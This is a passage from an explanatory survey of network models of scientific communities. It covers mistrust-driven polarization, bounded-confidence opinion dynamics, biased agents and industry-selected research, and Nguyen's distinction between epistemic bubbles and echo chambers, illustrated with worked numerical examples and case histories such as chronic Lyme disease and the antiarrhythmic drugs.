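Here P′(E) is how confident she is, after hearing Ian, that he really got that result. If it is 1, Jeffrey's rule gives the same answer as Bayes' rule. O'Connor and Weatherall make it depend on how far apart Jill and Ian are:

P′(E) = 1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − P(E))

The distance d is the difference between Jill's and Ian's credences in B, m is the strength of mistrust, and P(E) is the probability Jill gave to this result before Ian spoke. min(1, d × m) means d × m or 1, whichever is smaller. If Jill and Ian have the same credence, d is 0 and she believes him completely. As d grows, P′(E) falls until d × m reaches 1. At that point P′(E) equals P(E), which means she ignores his report.

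The two formulas combine into a simpler one. If D stands for min(1, d × m), then:

new credence = (1 − D) × (credence if she fully believed him) + D × (old credence)

Suppose Jill's credence in B is 0.2 and Ian's is 0.9, and B succeeds either 60 or 40 per cent of the time. If Jill fully believed Ian's seven successes, her credence would rise to 0.56. But the difference between their credences, d, is 0.7, so with m at 1 she moves 30 per cent of the way, to 0.31. In Jeffrey's rule, her probability for Ian's result rises from P(E) = 0.08 before she hears from him to P′(E) = 0.35 afterwards. With m at 1.5, d × m is 1.05, which the formula caps at 1, so P′(E) stays at 0.08 and her credence in B stays at 0.2.

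### Why the split lasts

If m is 1 and Ian's next three reports each show an average result of six successes in ten, Jill's credence rises to 0.37, then 0.45, then 0.54, and she starts testing B herself.

With m at 1.5, she never does. She thinks B is worse, so she doesn't test it and gets no results of her own. Only people like Ian test it, and she doesn't believe them. His results make him more confident, which moves his belief further from hers. She can't change his mind either, because she has no evidence about B to offer him.

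Once Ian is nearly certain of B, he can't influence anyone whose credence is below about 1 − 1/m. This threshold is one third when m is 1.5 and one half when m is 2. When m is 1 or less, everyone can still influence everyone else at least a little, and the group eventually agrees.

Evidence for B can also widen the gap between two people's credences while raising both. O'Connor and Weatherall give the example of two people with credences of 0.6 and 0.3. The first gets seven successes in ten and rises to 0.88. The second discounts the report and, with m at 2, rises only to 0.45, so the gap grows from 0.30 to 0.43. The second person can still catch up, and three more average reports would take her just past 0.5. But if she had started at 0.25, the first report would have raised her only to 0.36, leaving a gap of 0.52. She would then have ignored every later report and stayed at 0.36.

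O'Connor and Weatherall also tried a version with what they call anti-updating, in which people treat reports from those they strongly distrust as evidence for the opposite. The formula no longer caps d × m at 1, so P′(E) can fall below P(E), though never below 0. With m at 1.5, Ian's seven successes lower Jill's credence from 0.20 to 0.18, and more good results lower it further. Reports from the convinced members push the doubters' credences below 0.01, whereas in the first version these stay at various values below one half.

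### How often communities split

O'Connor and Weatherall simulated groups of 2 to 20 people, with m between 0 and 3 and B succeeding between 50.1 and 80 per cent of the time. They ran each setting 1,000 times. Across all settings of the version without anti-updating, 50 per cent of groups split, 40 per cent agreed on B and 10 per cent agreed on A. They note that these totals depend on which settings they included. They counted a group as split if even one member held out, so larger groups split slightly more often because they were more likely to contain one.

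Splits became more common as m rose above 1. Splits were rarer when B was much better than A, because clear evidence raised people's credences quickly, but with enough mistrust nearly every group still split. Even at m = 1, where permanent splits are impossible, groups took two to three times as long to agree as they did without mistrust.

Mistrust also left more people in error. Those who tested B persuaded most of the doubters when mistrust was mild, but most doubters stayed doubtful when it was strong. In a later version of the model, the share of people in error in divided groups approached one half as mistrust increased. This is roughly what would happen if nobody persuaded anybody, since the starting credences are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Anti-updating made splits slightly more common and usually left still more people in error, because the most convinced members drove away people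 whom moderate colleagues might have persuaded.

The exact formula for mistrust matters less than whether it ever cuts off influence completely. O'Connor and Weatherall tried several other formulas and found permanent splits whenever people ignored evidence from those whose beliefs were too far from their own. If a little influence always remained, groups eventually agreed, but this could take so long that the split was effectively permanent.

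Under conformity, communities split when they contained tight clusters with few links between them. Here everyone is already linked to everyone else, so there are no links left to add. (Mistrust may also lead people to cut links, but in this model they keep hearing results they don't believe.)

In earlier models, a community could split when people averaged only the opinions close to their own. But when Hegselmann and Krause gave everyone in such a model even a slight pull towards the truth, everyone eventually found it. O'Connor and Weatherall's doubters have no such pull, because they get no evidence about B once they stop testing it and stop believing the people who still test it.

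### The dispute over chronic Lyme disease

O'Connor and Weatherall's main example is a medical dispute. In the mid-1970s, hundreds of people around Lyme, Connecticut, had joint pain, extreme fatigue and other unexplained symptoms. The rheumatologist Allen Steere identified a new illness, which he and others traced to tick bites. Willy Burgdorfer isolated the bacterium that caused it. Antibiotics helped many patients dramatically.

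By the early 1990s, Steere worried that doctors were using Lyme disease as a catch-all diagnosis and giving harmful courses of antibiotics to people who didn't need them. He called for more careful diagnosis, and patients sent him death threats. Doctors have since disagreed about whether the infection can survive a short course of antibiotics and whether long courses help people who remain ill.

Patients with "chronic Lyme", and the doctors who treat them, say that long courses of antibiotics work, citing studies in which macaques and other animals still tested positive after intensive treatment. Most physicians believe these patients have lasting damage from an earlier infection, or other poorly understood conditions such as chronic fatigue syndrome, and cite randomised trials in which long courses brought no benefit. Each side has access to the other's evidence but discounts it. Establishment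 doctors regard their opponents as quacks, and their opponents think Steere and his colleagues serve the interests of industry.

Both sides seem to want to help patients and find out the truth, so O'Connor and Weatherall ask how they could have come to disagree so much. They answer that distrust of people with different beliefs would be enough, even without bad research, bribery or biased reasoning. They claim only that their model shows how this could happen in principle, not that it did.

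The case also departs from the model, where the doubters in a lasting split are always wrong because people who keep testing a worse option see it fail and give it up. If long courses of antibiotics don't work, the doctors who prescribe them should have learned this from their own patients. Something outside the model would have to explain why they haven't, such as patients who may recover on their own while their doctors credit the drugs. The sceptics' case also rests partly on trials of the treatment, whereas the model's doubters simply avoid the option they doubt.

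O'Connor and Weatherall suggest asking a neutral group of researchers to review the evidence, because each side might trust people whose beliefs are closer to its own. This makes sense in the model. When m is 1.5, Jill ignores Ian, but results from someone with credence 0.55 would have nearly half their full effect on her.

### When one disagreement spreads to others

People who disagree about one subject often disagree about others that seem unrelated. In the United States, for example, those who reject climate science also tend to think that widespread gun ownership carries little risk. A common explanation is that an underlying ideology or personality type produces both beliefs. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2020) shows that distrust can make beliefs correlate without any such common cause.

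They give each person two separate bandit problems and let trust depend on both. The distance between two people is now:

d = √((difference on question 1)² + (difference on question 2)²)

Suppose Jill has credence 0.1 that vaccines are safe and Ian has 0.9. They nearly agree about genetically modified crops, with credences of 0.5 and 0.6 that the crops are safe. If Jill judged Ian only by his view of the crops, d would be 0.1, and with m at 1 his results on crops would have 90 per cent of their full effect on her. But their disagreement about vaccines raises d to 0.81, so his results have only 19 per cent of their full effect. With m at 1.5, she ignores his results. She will learn about crops mainly from people who share her doubts about vaccines, and her opinion on crops will tend to follow theirs.

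In one set of simulations, half the group began certain of the right answer to the first question and the other half certain of the wrong one. Opinions on the second question started out random. In every setting that Weatherall and O'Connor tried, when the group split on the second question too, people's answers to the two questions were more strongly correlated than when people judged each question separately. Which camp ended up with which answer to the second question varied by chance from run to run, because the questions themselves were unrelated.

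Party membership or race could play the same role as the first belief. If people distrust evidence from another social group, the groups may come to disagree about questions unrelated to what separates them.

The correlation also appeared when people started with random opinions on both questions, so the community didn't need to be divided beforehand. Groups split more often than they did when people judged each question separately, because each extra question gave people another way to be far apart. With three questions, answers were again more correlated than they would otherwise have been, though usually by a smaller margin.

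The correlation was strongest at intermediate levels of mistrust. When mistrust was very high, people broke into four camps, one for each combination of answers to two questions. The correlation then fell even though the community was more divided.

People generally held fewer true beliefs as mistrust increased. The one exception was in simulations that began with two camps, where accuracy improved slightly as m rose from 0 to about 0.7. Mistrust this mild can't cause a permanent split, but it does slow learning. Like missing links between people, this may keep them from settling on the wrong answer too soon.

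These results depend on the assumption that every disagreement reduces trust. Weatherall and O'Connor point out that people might instead judge one another by the question on which they agree most. Jill would then trust Ian because of their similar views on crops, and considering more questions could only bring people closer. Weatherall and O'Connor also don't rule out that ideology sometimes links beliefs; they claim only that beliefs can become linked without it.

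### Is it reasonable to discount people who seem unreliable?

Sensible people use the rule that divides these communities. If a doctor says that cow's milk has no nutrition in it, a parent has good reason to doubt the doctor's other advice. Scientists can't check every result themselves, and a colleague who has reached what looks like the wrong conclusion may well have made mistakes elsewhere. O'Connor and Weatherall therefore call the rule justifiable for an individual, although it makes the community less accurate.

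*Comment on "Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the three-question model with new code and disputes this conclusion. With 200 people and m set to 2, some had all three answers right after 20 rounds, while others had formed factions that were each wrong about at least one. The post argues that the factions result from a false assumption, not from a conflict between what is good for individuals and what is good for the group. People in the model assume that those who disagree with them produce misleading evidence, but nobody in it does. One reader replied that if people sometimes misreported evidence to favour their own beliefs, distrust might work better than believing everyone.

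Ideally, then, people would trust others as much as they deserve, and they might learn how much that is from experience. They try to do so in Laputa, the computer model behind Angere and Olsson's study of how often scientists should publish. As in that study, people pass on only verdicts (or, in another interpretation, arguments for one side), and a listener weighs each one by r, her estimate of how likely the speaker is to be right. If r is below one half, she takes whatever he says as evidence for the opposite. She also revises r according to whether he said what she expected:

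| | He says what she already believes | He says the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| She trusts him (r above 0.5) | Her belief grows stronger and her trust rises | Her belief weakens and her trust falls |
| She distrusts him (r below 0.5) | Her belief weakens and her trust rises | Her belief grows stronger and her trust falls |

*A Bayesian Simulation Model of Group Deliberation and Polarization* (Olsson, 2013) describes two honest people who both lean towards a true claim but distrust each other (r = 0.38). Each argues for the claim, and each takes the other's argument as evidence against it. One of them soon doubts the claim enough to argue against it, which the other takes as evidence for it. They end up certain of opposite answers and trust each other less than they did at the start.

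Olsson simulated larger groups whose members talked to each other without gathering new evidence. The groups came to agree when their members trusted honest speakers or distrusted dishonest ones. (He calls this "polarization", because psychologists use the word for like-minded people becoming more extreme.) Groups typically divided when trust and honesty didn't match. This fits the LessWrong author's objection, but it also shows that learning from experience may not correct a mismatch. The two people in the example judge each other by their own beliefs, so each new disagreement seems to confirm their suspicions.

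Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel (2018), in *Polarization in groups of Bayesian agents*, used Laputa to study groups whose members could also gather evidence. They varied people's starting beliefs and levels of trust to create 285 kinds of group. According to Olsson (2020), in *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize*, all 285 divided to some degree, most as deeply as possible. When Pallavicini and colleagues kept trust fixed, groups still divided, but more slowly.

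Pallavicini and colleagues suggest that the simulated agents in Laputa fall short of what rationality requires, because they lose trust in peers who disagree with them but not in their own ability to investigate. Olsson replies that this can't be the root cause of the split, because groups can divide even when nobody investigates. He attributes it to the agents' assumption that a source may be wrong more often than right. Suppose Mary has credence 0.75 in a claim and puts the reliability of a source at 0.54, while John has credence 0.25 and puts it at 0.46. When the source says the claim is true, Mary's credence rises to 0.78 and John's falls to 0.22. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly, and if the source keeps repeating the claim, they will become nearly certain of opposite answers.

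Olsson concludes that a divided community may be rational, and adds that a group's average credence in the truth can rise even as the group divides. If John had started at 0.1, the average would have risen from 0.425 to about 0.5. But John would still have become almost certain of a falsehood, and both of them would have done better to trust a reliable source.

Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, accepts that models like these can explain lasting disagreement and opposite reactions to the same evidence, but doubts that they can explain why people's beliefs so often shift in predictable directions as they sort into ideological camps. A standard Bayesian can't expect her own credence to rise, because if she did, she would already have raised it.

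If some distrust is necessary, it can be based on people's results rather than their beliefs. In 1954 the heads of major tobacco firms set up a committee, supposedly to investigate the health effects of smoking. It spread selected, misleading results, which scientists needed some way to discount. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest distrusting sources whose results keep differing statistically from most others, and Weatherall gives similar advice in the lecture slides *Polarization and Factionalization*. In the bandit model, this rule would expose somebody who fakes results, and it would not penalise honest people for their opinions. It would be riskier in a field where most researchers share a faulty method. Doctors who looked for stomach bacteria with a silver stain, for example, would have kept getting different results from colleagues whose stains missed the bacteria, and the rule could have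 led others to distrust them.

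## How communities sort themselves: homophily, changing links and selective funding

In O'Connor and Weatherall's models, people who distrust a colleague still hear her results. In real life, they can stop reading her papers or move to a department where nobody shares her views. Social scientists call the tendency to form links with similar people homophily. People may be similar in age, language or profession, but this section mostly concerns similarity in belief.

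When modellers fix the network in advance, they can run the same problem on a ring and on a complete network and attribute the difference in beliefs to the links. In an endogenous network, links shape members' beliefs but also change with those beliefs or with members' track records. A close-knit group may therefore share a belief because its members persuaded one another, or because they already held it and sought one another out.

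People also choose contacts by how much effort they require. Zollman describes economic models in which each link brings information but takes work to maintain. The best network for the group as a whole is then empty, complete or a star, depending on how much work a link takes. A star connects everyone with as few links as possible, but it can be one of the least accurate networks when people average their opinions, because the person at its centre has too much influence.

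### One round of sorting

Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence*, studied people who listen only to those who roughly agree with them. Each person's opinion is a number, and everyone has the same confidence bound, ε. In each round, all of them update at once:

new opinion = average of all opinions within ε of one's own, including one's own

Suppose ε is 0.2 and five people start with credences of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8. Each credence is within 0.2 of the next, so a chain of links connects the whole group.

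| Person | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

In the first round, the third person listens to one person below her and two above, so she moves up to 0.65. The second person listens to one on each side and stays at 0.40. They are now 0.25 apart and stop listening to each other. The group has lost one of its five links, the only one between the first two people and the other three. Each side then settles on its own average. Such a split is permanent, as Hegselmann and Krause proved, because everyone now averages only with people on their own side of the gap.

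If the fifth person had started at 1.0 instead of 0.8, all five would have agreed on 0.6 after six rounds. Her opinion would at first have been too far from the third person's to influence it, so the third person would have stayed in the middle and kept the two sides connected. A person with a more extreme opinion can therefore do less to divide a group than a person with a less extreme one.

Hegselmann and Krause also simulated 625 people with random starting opinions between 0 and 1. In single runs, 38 separate opinions survived when ε was 0.01, two camps remained when it was 0.15, and everyone reached one opinion when it was 0.25. The camps form because people at the extremes have neighbours on only one side, so they move inwards and gather in clusters. These clusters then pull in people from the thinly populated space between them.

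As ε rises, the outcome can change erratically, and a group that agrees at one value may split at a higher one. *Bounded Confidence Revisited* (Hegselmann, 2023) thus corrects the impression, which the original paper had encouraged, that more open-minded people always divide less. Finding every such case requires exact fractions, because even a tiny rounding error can change who listens to whom. In the five-person example, an ordinary computer program may calculate that 0.6 and 0.8 are slightly more than 0.2 apart, and so cut two of the links at the start.

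Real people don't seem to have such a sharp cut-off. *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* reports two experiments in which researchers varied how far a source's opinion was from a participant's own, and whether the participant liked the source. Participants showed no tendency to move away from disliked sources, which also counts against the "anti-updating" version of O'Connor and Weatherall's model. In general, they moved further toward the source when its opinion was more distant. But the researchers chose whose opinion each participant saw. People may respond reasonably to a distant opinion when shown one, and still spend their time with those who agree with them.

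### Sorting by several beliefs, or by arguments

In 1997 the political scientist Robert Axelrod published a model of how people influence their neighbours. Each person has a fixed place on a grid and a set of features, such as her answers to five questions. The more answers she shares with a neighbour, the more likely she is to copy another from him. If they share two of the five, she has a 40 per cent chance of copying a third when they meet. If she copies it, the chance rises to 60 per cent the next time they meet. If they share none, neither can influence the other.

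Copying makes neighbours more alike, but it can leave the grid divided into regions that have nothing in common. Copying stops when every pair of neighbours shares either all their answers or none. If each question has ten possible answers, two people who answer five questions at random will have no answers in common 59 per cent of the time. With ten questions, this falls to 35 per cent. Axelrod accordingly found that the number of separate regions fell when there were more questions and rose when each question had more possible answers.

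Weatherall and O'Connor found nearly the opposite in their model of distrust, where extra questions made splits more common. The difference comes from how people treat partial agreement. In Axelrod's model, one shared answer is enough to keep two people in contact, whereas in Weatherall and O'Connor's, one large disagreement can end their influence on each other. Whether shared interests hold a community together despite a dispute about AI depends on which model better describes its members.

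In Axelrod's model, people copy from one neighbour at a time. *Local Convergence and Global Diversity* (2011) extends the model by combining homophily with influence from a group, and finds that this makes differences between groups much more robust. It concludes that a society may stay diverse because its groups discourage experimentation, rather than because people experiment. So even in a society with many opinions, few people may be testing them.

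Axelrod's copying and Hegselmann and Krause's averaging can't produce an opinion more extreme than the most extreme one people started with. Mäs and Flache (2013), in *Differentiation without Distancing*, showed how a population can still split into increasingly opposed camps, even if nobody wants to differ from people they dislike. In their model, people exchange arguments for and against a claim, and the network changes over time. Zollman reports that a tendency to talk to similar people was enough to divide the population.

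In a simplified case, Ana and Ben each know two arguments for a new treatment and one against. Each person's opinion is the share of the arguments they know that are favourable, so both start at 0.67. They know the same argument against but different ones in favour. After they share all their arguments, each knows four for and one against, and both opinions rise to 0.8. If they had averaged their opinions instead, neither opinion would have changed. If Ana had talked instead to someone with two new arguments against, her opinion would have fallen to 0.4.

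All these arguments may be good ones. Ana and Ben become too confident because they have heard an unrepresentative selection. They could correct this by seeking out the best arguments on the other side, even if they continued to spend most of their time together. (Real people also weigh arguments instead of merely counting them, so one strong objection may matter more than four weak points in favour.)

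These models show what follows if people prefer similar company. The preference is an assumption, so the models can't explain why people have it or establish how strong it is in any real community.

### Why groups that rarely talk take longer to agree

Homophily may also slow agreement without preventing it. Golub and Jackson, who found when a growing crowd becomes wise, showed in 2012 that it does this when people average their neighbours' opinions. The simplest case has two groups of equal size. Everyone gives a share q of her attention to the other group and the rest to her own, herself included. After each round:

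new gap between the groups' averages = (1 − 2q) × old gap

Suppose one group starts with an average credence of 0.8 and the other with 0.2.

| Attention to the other group (q) | Fall in the gap per round | Rounds until the gap is below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 6 |
| 5% | 10% | 39 |
| 1% | 2% | 203 |

Both groups approach 0.5 in every case. The number of links makes no difference in this example as long as the share of attention stays the same. Someone with a hundred contacts, five of them in the other group, slows agreement just as much as someone with twenty contacts, one of them in the other group. An observer who checked after ten rounds could easily mistake slow agreement for a permanent split.

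Nobody in this example receives new evidence, so the delay doesn't improve the final answer and only keeps people's opinions further from it for longer. In the bandit model, however, delay can help. If two groups take 39 rounds to agree instead of six, one may keep testing the doubtful option for much longer, and its results may show that the option is better, though any delay after that only does harm.

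### Insular fields and the outsiders who depend on them

Scientific specialists also talk mostly to one another. Mayo-Wilson (2013), in *Reliability of Testimonial Norms in Scientific Communities*, modelled medical researchers who each study one of several pills. Researchers who study the same pill share their patients' results. They tell the other researchers only whether they think the pill works, because outsiders often lack the time or training to judge the data.

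Mayo-Wilson simulated about 4,500 random networks of 50 to 100 researchers in five specialties. He measured a researcher's insularity as the share of her links that stayed within her specialty. When everyone understood each other perfectly, more insular networks reached the truth sooner. More links within a specialty gave each researcher more data on her own pill, and discovering the answer took far longer than spreading it.

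Mayo-Wilson then let people sometimes misunderstand each other, hearing "it works" as "it doesn't" or the reverse. More insular networks now had more false beliefs about other specialties, because news had to pass through more people to reach outsiders. If each person in a chain mishears with probability p, the chance that the message is wrong after k steps is:

(1 − (1 − 2p)^k) / 2

If each step has a probability p of 5 per cent of reversing the message, the message is wrong 5 per cent of the time after one step, 9.5 per cent after two and 17 per cent after four. An insular field may know its subject well while the public, and even scientists in other fields, have a garbled idea of what it has found.

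Outsiders could reduce these errors by choosing their sources well. People who asked whichever neighbour was closest to an expert made fewer mistakes than those who asked an expert if they knew one and otherwise asked someone at random. Their error rate also rose much more slowly as the network became more insular. People who polled several neighbours equally close to an expert did better still.

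Adopting the majority view among one's contacts is riskier. Suppose six non-experts all know one another, and each also has two outside contacts. All six wrongly believe that a pill works. Each hears five people say that it works and at most two say that it doesn't, so all six keep their belief. Mayo-Wilson found that communities following this rule can remain wrong permanently, even without misunderstandings. If people instead adopted the view of one randomly chosen contact, the truth would eventually spread. Following the majority has much the same effect as conformity, even though the six aren't trying to fit in.

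The model gives less support to the idea that insular fields are right about their own subjects. Mayo-Wilson assumes that every researcher's method eventually finds the truth about her pill and that she keeps collecting data whatever she believes. So, unlike a group in the bandit model, a field in his model cannot drop a good treatment and stop testing it.

### Choosing sources by their record

The people in the models so far disagree honestly. In *The Problem of Intransigently Biased Agents*, Holman and Bruner (2015) added an agent to Zollman's bandit model who never changes their mind, whatever the evidence, and found that the community then never settles on the truth.

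For example, suppose a standard treatment works 60 per cent of the time and a company's drug works 50 per cent of the time, but the company's scientist always reports 70 per cent for the drug. Honest doctors try the drug, see that it is worse and stop using it. They then get no new results of their own on the drug, but the company's reports keep arriving. Their estimate of its success rate rises until it passes 60 per cent, so they try it again, see poor results and stop again. This cycle repeats forever, taking longer each time because the company's reports have more past results to outweigh.

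This is why dense networks can do better when some members are biased, as Rosenstock and colleagues noted. More links give each member more honest results to dilute the false ones, but this works only while honest people are still testing the drug.

One of two remedies Holman and Bruner explored was to let people choose whom to trust, so that the honest members can isolate the biased one. If doctors choose by comparing results, someone who has tried the drug on 100 patients will usually have had between 40 and 60 successes, so a colleague who repeatedly reports 70 out of 100 soon stands out. Comparing results is safer than cutting off everyone with a different opinion, because an honest colleague who favours the drug will still report about 50 successes in 100. But a doctor who has never tried the drug has no results to compare with anyone's.

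### A funder who corrupts nobody

Comparing results also works less well when honest researchers use different methods. In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, Holman and Bruner (2017) argue that a company can then mislead a field by funding researchers whose methods already favour its product, without changing anyone's opinion.

Their example is a class of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Most heart attacks begin with an irregular heartbeat, so doctors hoped the drugs would prevent them. The Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown, who proposed the idea, warned in 1979 that the drugs might also be dangerous. His team judged the drugs by whether patients survived, while other researchers, including Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle, judged them by whether the heartbeat became more regular, which they could measure in days or weeks instead of years.

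Drug companies funded researchers who used the quicker measure. Those researchers published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and the measure gradually became standard even among scientists without company money. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, companies cancelled his contracts. In 1989 a large randomised trial reported that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

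Morganroth held the same views before and after he worked with industry, and several company-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. Holman and Bruner therefore think the companies selected researchers instead of corrupting them. But the history doesn't show how much the companies' money mattered, because the quicker measure was also much cheaper and might have spread without it.

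Holman and Bruner tested the idea in a version of Zollman's 2010 model with 20 researchers. The drug succeeds 45 per cent of the time and giving no treatment succeeds 50 per cent of the time, but each researcher's method makes either option look somewhat better or worse than it is. Researchers occasionally leave, and each newcomer learns the method of an existing member. Newcomers are more likely to learn from members who run more trials. The company pays for extra trials by any researcher whose method overstates the drug's success rate by more than a set margin, such as three percentage points.

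Suppose each of 20 researchers runs 75 trials per round, and four of them use methods that make the drug look better than it is. A newcomer has a 20 per cent chance of learning one of these methods. If the company pays for 100 more trials by each of the four, the chance rises to 37 per cent. If eight researchers use these methods and each receives the same funding, it rises to 61 per cent. The researchers also see more results from these methods, so more of them come to believe in the drug.

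Even modest funding made the community much less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding lowered the chance further. If everyone used the same unbiased method, the company's money had no effect because there were no favorable researchers to select. When methods varied, some communities settled on the worse option even without funding, since a method that favored it could spread by chance. In Zollman's work, variety keeps a community from settling too early, but here it lets a funder select the researchers whose methods favor its product.

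The results were broadly the same in dense and sparse networks, so rearranging the links is unlikely to solve the problem. Adding an independent funder can make it worse. Suppose a public agency supports anyone who runs at least 75 trials per round. Two researchers can each run 60 on their own, but the company funds another 20 for one of them, so only she qualifies. The agency has no preference about the result, but its support adds to the company's influence. In the simulations, the community did significantly better when the agency ignored company-funded trials in deciding whom to support.

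A foundation, like a company, could shift a field in this way by supporting only researchers whose methods tend to suggest that AI will cause a catastrophe, or only those whose methods tend to suggest that it won't. A researcher doesn't answer this concern by truthfully saying that the money never influenced her, because the concern is about which researchers received it.

### What an isolated minority can preserve

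Insularity can also preserve an option that the rest of the community has dropped too early. Suppose that treatment B works 60 per cent of the time, but doctors know only that its rate is either 60 or 40 per cent. Three doctors in the mainstream each try it on ten patients, and it works for 13 of the 30. A result that poor or worse happens about one time in twenty. The mainstream's credence that B is better than the old treatment falls from 0.6 to 0.23, and its members stop using B.

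Two other doctors have a credence of 0.7 in B but haven't tried it yet. If they hear the mainstream's results, their credence falls to 0.32 and nobody tests B again. If they are cut off from the mainstream, they each begin testing B on ten patients per round, and typically see 12 successes and 8 failures between them. After two rounds, they can show the mainstream 24 successes in 40 patients. If the mainstream doctors believe these results, their credence rises to 0.88 and they return to B.

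The two doctors' isolation would do little harm if B really worked only 40 per cent of the time. A typical round of their own results would lower their credence to 0.32, and they would give up B too. But their results can correct them only if they keep testing B. If they only reassured each other that B worked, isolation would protect their belief just as well whether it was true or false.

The mainstream also benefits from the minority's discovery only if someone there listens to the minority. Zollman's survey cites Wu (2023) among the models in which ignoring a subgroup helps a community stay diverse. If the subgroup still listens to everyone else, it can end up better informed than those who ignore it. Suppose eight mainstream doctors and two ignored ones each treat ten patients with B per round. The mainstream doctors learn from 80 results and the ignored doctors from all 100. But unlike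 the isolated pair, the ignored doctors also see the mainstream's unlucky results, which may lead them to give up B as well.

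## Epistemic bubbles and echo chambers

The isolated doctors who kept testing treatment B had never heard the mainstream's discouraging results. The doubters in O'Connor and Weatherall's model heard every result but disbelieved the ones that came from people unlike themselves. In everyday speech, we might call either group an "echo chamber". The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2018) that these are different conditions with different cures, and that people who write about social media have often confused them.

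### Missing voices and distrusted voices

Nguyen defines an epistemic bubble as a social epistemic structure with "inadequate coverage through a process of exclusion by omission". The structure consists of the people, media and other sources from which someone learns about the world, and its coverage is inadequate if relevant evidence or arguments don't reach her. Nguyen imagines getting all his news from professors of aesthetics who are all intelligent and reliable. He would hear about new work in opera and ballet but might not learn that his country was sliding into fascism. Bubbles usually form without anyone intending it. People choose friends because they like them, friends tend to be alike, and people then get their news from those friends.

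A bubble can also make people overconfident. Suppose someone believes that the Paleo diet is best and surrounds herself with people she trusts because they agree. Even if each of them reached that view independently, their agreement is no evidence for it, because she would have chosen people who agreed with her whether or not the diet worked. In a cascade, by contrast, agreement is weak evidence because people copied one another.

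An echo chamber, in Nguyen's sense, is an epistemic community that meets three conditions:

- It creates "a significant disparity in trust between members and non-members".
- It does this by discrediting non-members as unreliable, malicious or dishonest, while giving members very high credibility.
- People must broadly agree with certain core beliefs to belong, and these include beliefs that support the disparity in trust.

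Outsiders' views may circulate freely in an echo chamber. Nguyen builds on a study by Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh. Limbaugh constantly attacked the mainstream media and explained opposing views in ways that made anyone who held them seem untrustworthy. A community can also be both a bubble and an echo chamber, to varying degrees.

### How members learn to expect criticism

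Nguyen gives the example of a cult leader who teaches that alien ghosts from Mars control the mind of everyone outside the group. The leader says the ghosts hate the group for knowing this, so outsiders will call it a cult and its members lunatics. When outsiders do, their criticism loses its force because the doctrine already explains it, and the leader gains credit for a successful prediction. The philosopher Endre Begby calls this evidential preemption. Nguyen doesn't make it part of his definition of an echo chamber, but he says that every plausible real echo chamber he has come across has something like it.

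How much outsiders' criticism should raise a member's confidence in the leader depends on how likely she thinks that criticism would be if he were wrong. Suppose she has credence 0.8 in the doctrine, or odds of four to one. She thinks outsiders would call the group a cult with probability 0.9 if the doctrine is true and 0.6 if it is false. Their criticism then multiplies her odds by 1.5, and her credence rises to 0.86. But outsiders would be at least as likely to call the group a cult if the doctrine were false. A careful member would put both probabilities at 0.9, so the criticism would leave her credence unchanged at 0.8.

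The same reasoning can lead a group to dismiss evidence from its own members. Members of one online forum believed that a pizza restaurant was the site of a child-trafficking ring run by leading Democrats. One of them, Edgar Welch, went there with an assault rifle to investigate, found no captive children, and surrendered to the police. Other members concluded that he was a paid actor.

### Exposure, trust and starting again

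People in an epistemic bubble have no prior reason to dismiss the voices they have missed, so hearing them may be enough to burst the bubble. Nguyen thinks people are to blame for staying in a bubble if they could easily look further but don't. In an echo chamber, exposure alone does nothing or makes matters worse. Offering "neutral" evidence doesn't help, because people rely on others for nearly all their evidence. Even a climatologist who analyses the data herself depends on statisticians, chemists and the programmers who wrote her software.

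A conscientious person can be trapped in an echo chamber through no fault of her own. Nguyen imagines a teenager whose parents, relatives and teachers all belong to one. She reasonably trusted them as a child, and by the time she meets outside sources, she already has beliefs that discredit those sources. She seeks out new sources, investigates supposed experts and puts more trust in theories whose predictions come true. These habits would serve her well in other settings, but she judges every source by standards she learned in the echo chamber.

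She would probably have rejected the group's view if she had met the wider world first. That violates a principle Nguyen takes from the philosopher Thomas Kelly, that what it is reasonable to believe depends on one's total evidence, not on the order in which it arrived. O'Connor and Weatherall's rule for discounting evidence also violates it. Suppose a girl has credence 0.5 in B. A believer (credence 0.9) reports seven successes in ten, and a doubter (credence 0.1) reports three in ten. If she trusted both fully, the reports would cancel out. With mistrust m at 1.5, she ends at 0.56 if she hears the believer first and 0.44 if she hears the doubter first. If the believer gives her two such reports before she meets the doubter, her credence reaches 0.79 and she ignores the doubter.

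In theory, the teenager could escape through what Nguyen calls a "social epistemic reboot". She would suspend all her beliefs, including those about whom to trust, and start again by giving every source the same provisional trust. Descartes also proposed to discard his beliefs and start over, but he would accept only what was certain, whereas she could rely on other people from the start.

This is demanding, and a member who can explain everything she hears has no apparent reason to attempt it. Nguyen's real-life example is Derek Black, whose father raised him to be a neo-Nazi leader. At college, Matthew Stevenson, a Jewish fellow student, invited him to Shabbat dinners and slowly won his trust. Black eventually left the movement and spent years rebuilding his view of the world. Nguyen concludes that leaving an echo chamber begins with trusting an outsider. One success can't show how often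 this works, and Nguyen leaves open how to build such trust reliably.

### Three hard cases

Some communities that seem healthy nearly meet the definition of an echo chamber. Cardiff University's *Am I in an echo chamber?* describes medical researchers who trust people with the right publications and appointments and ignore almost everyone else. They have to, because listening to everyone with an idea would take up all their time. One of their core beliefs, that training and peer review make people reliable, supports this large difference in trust between insiders and outsiders.

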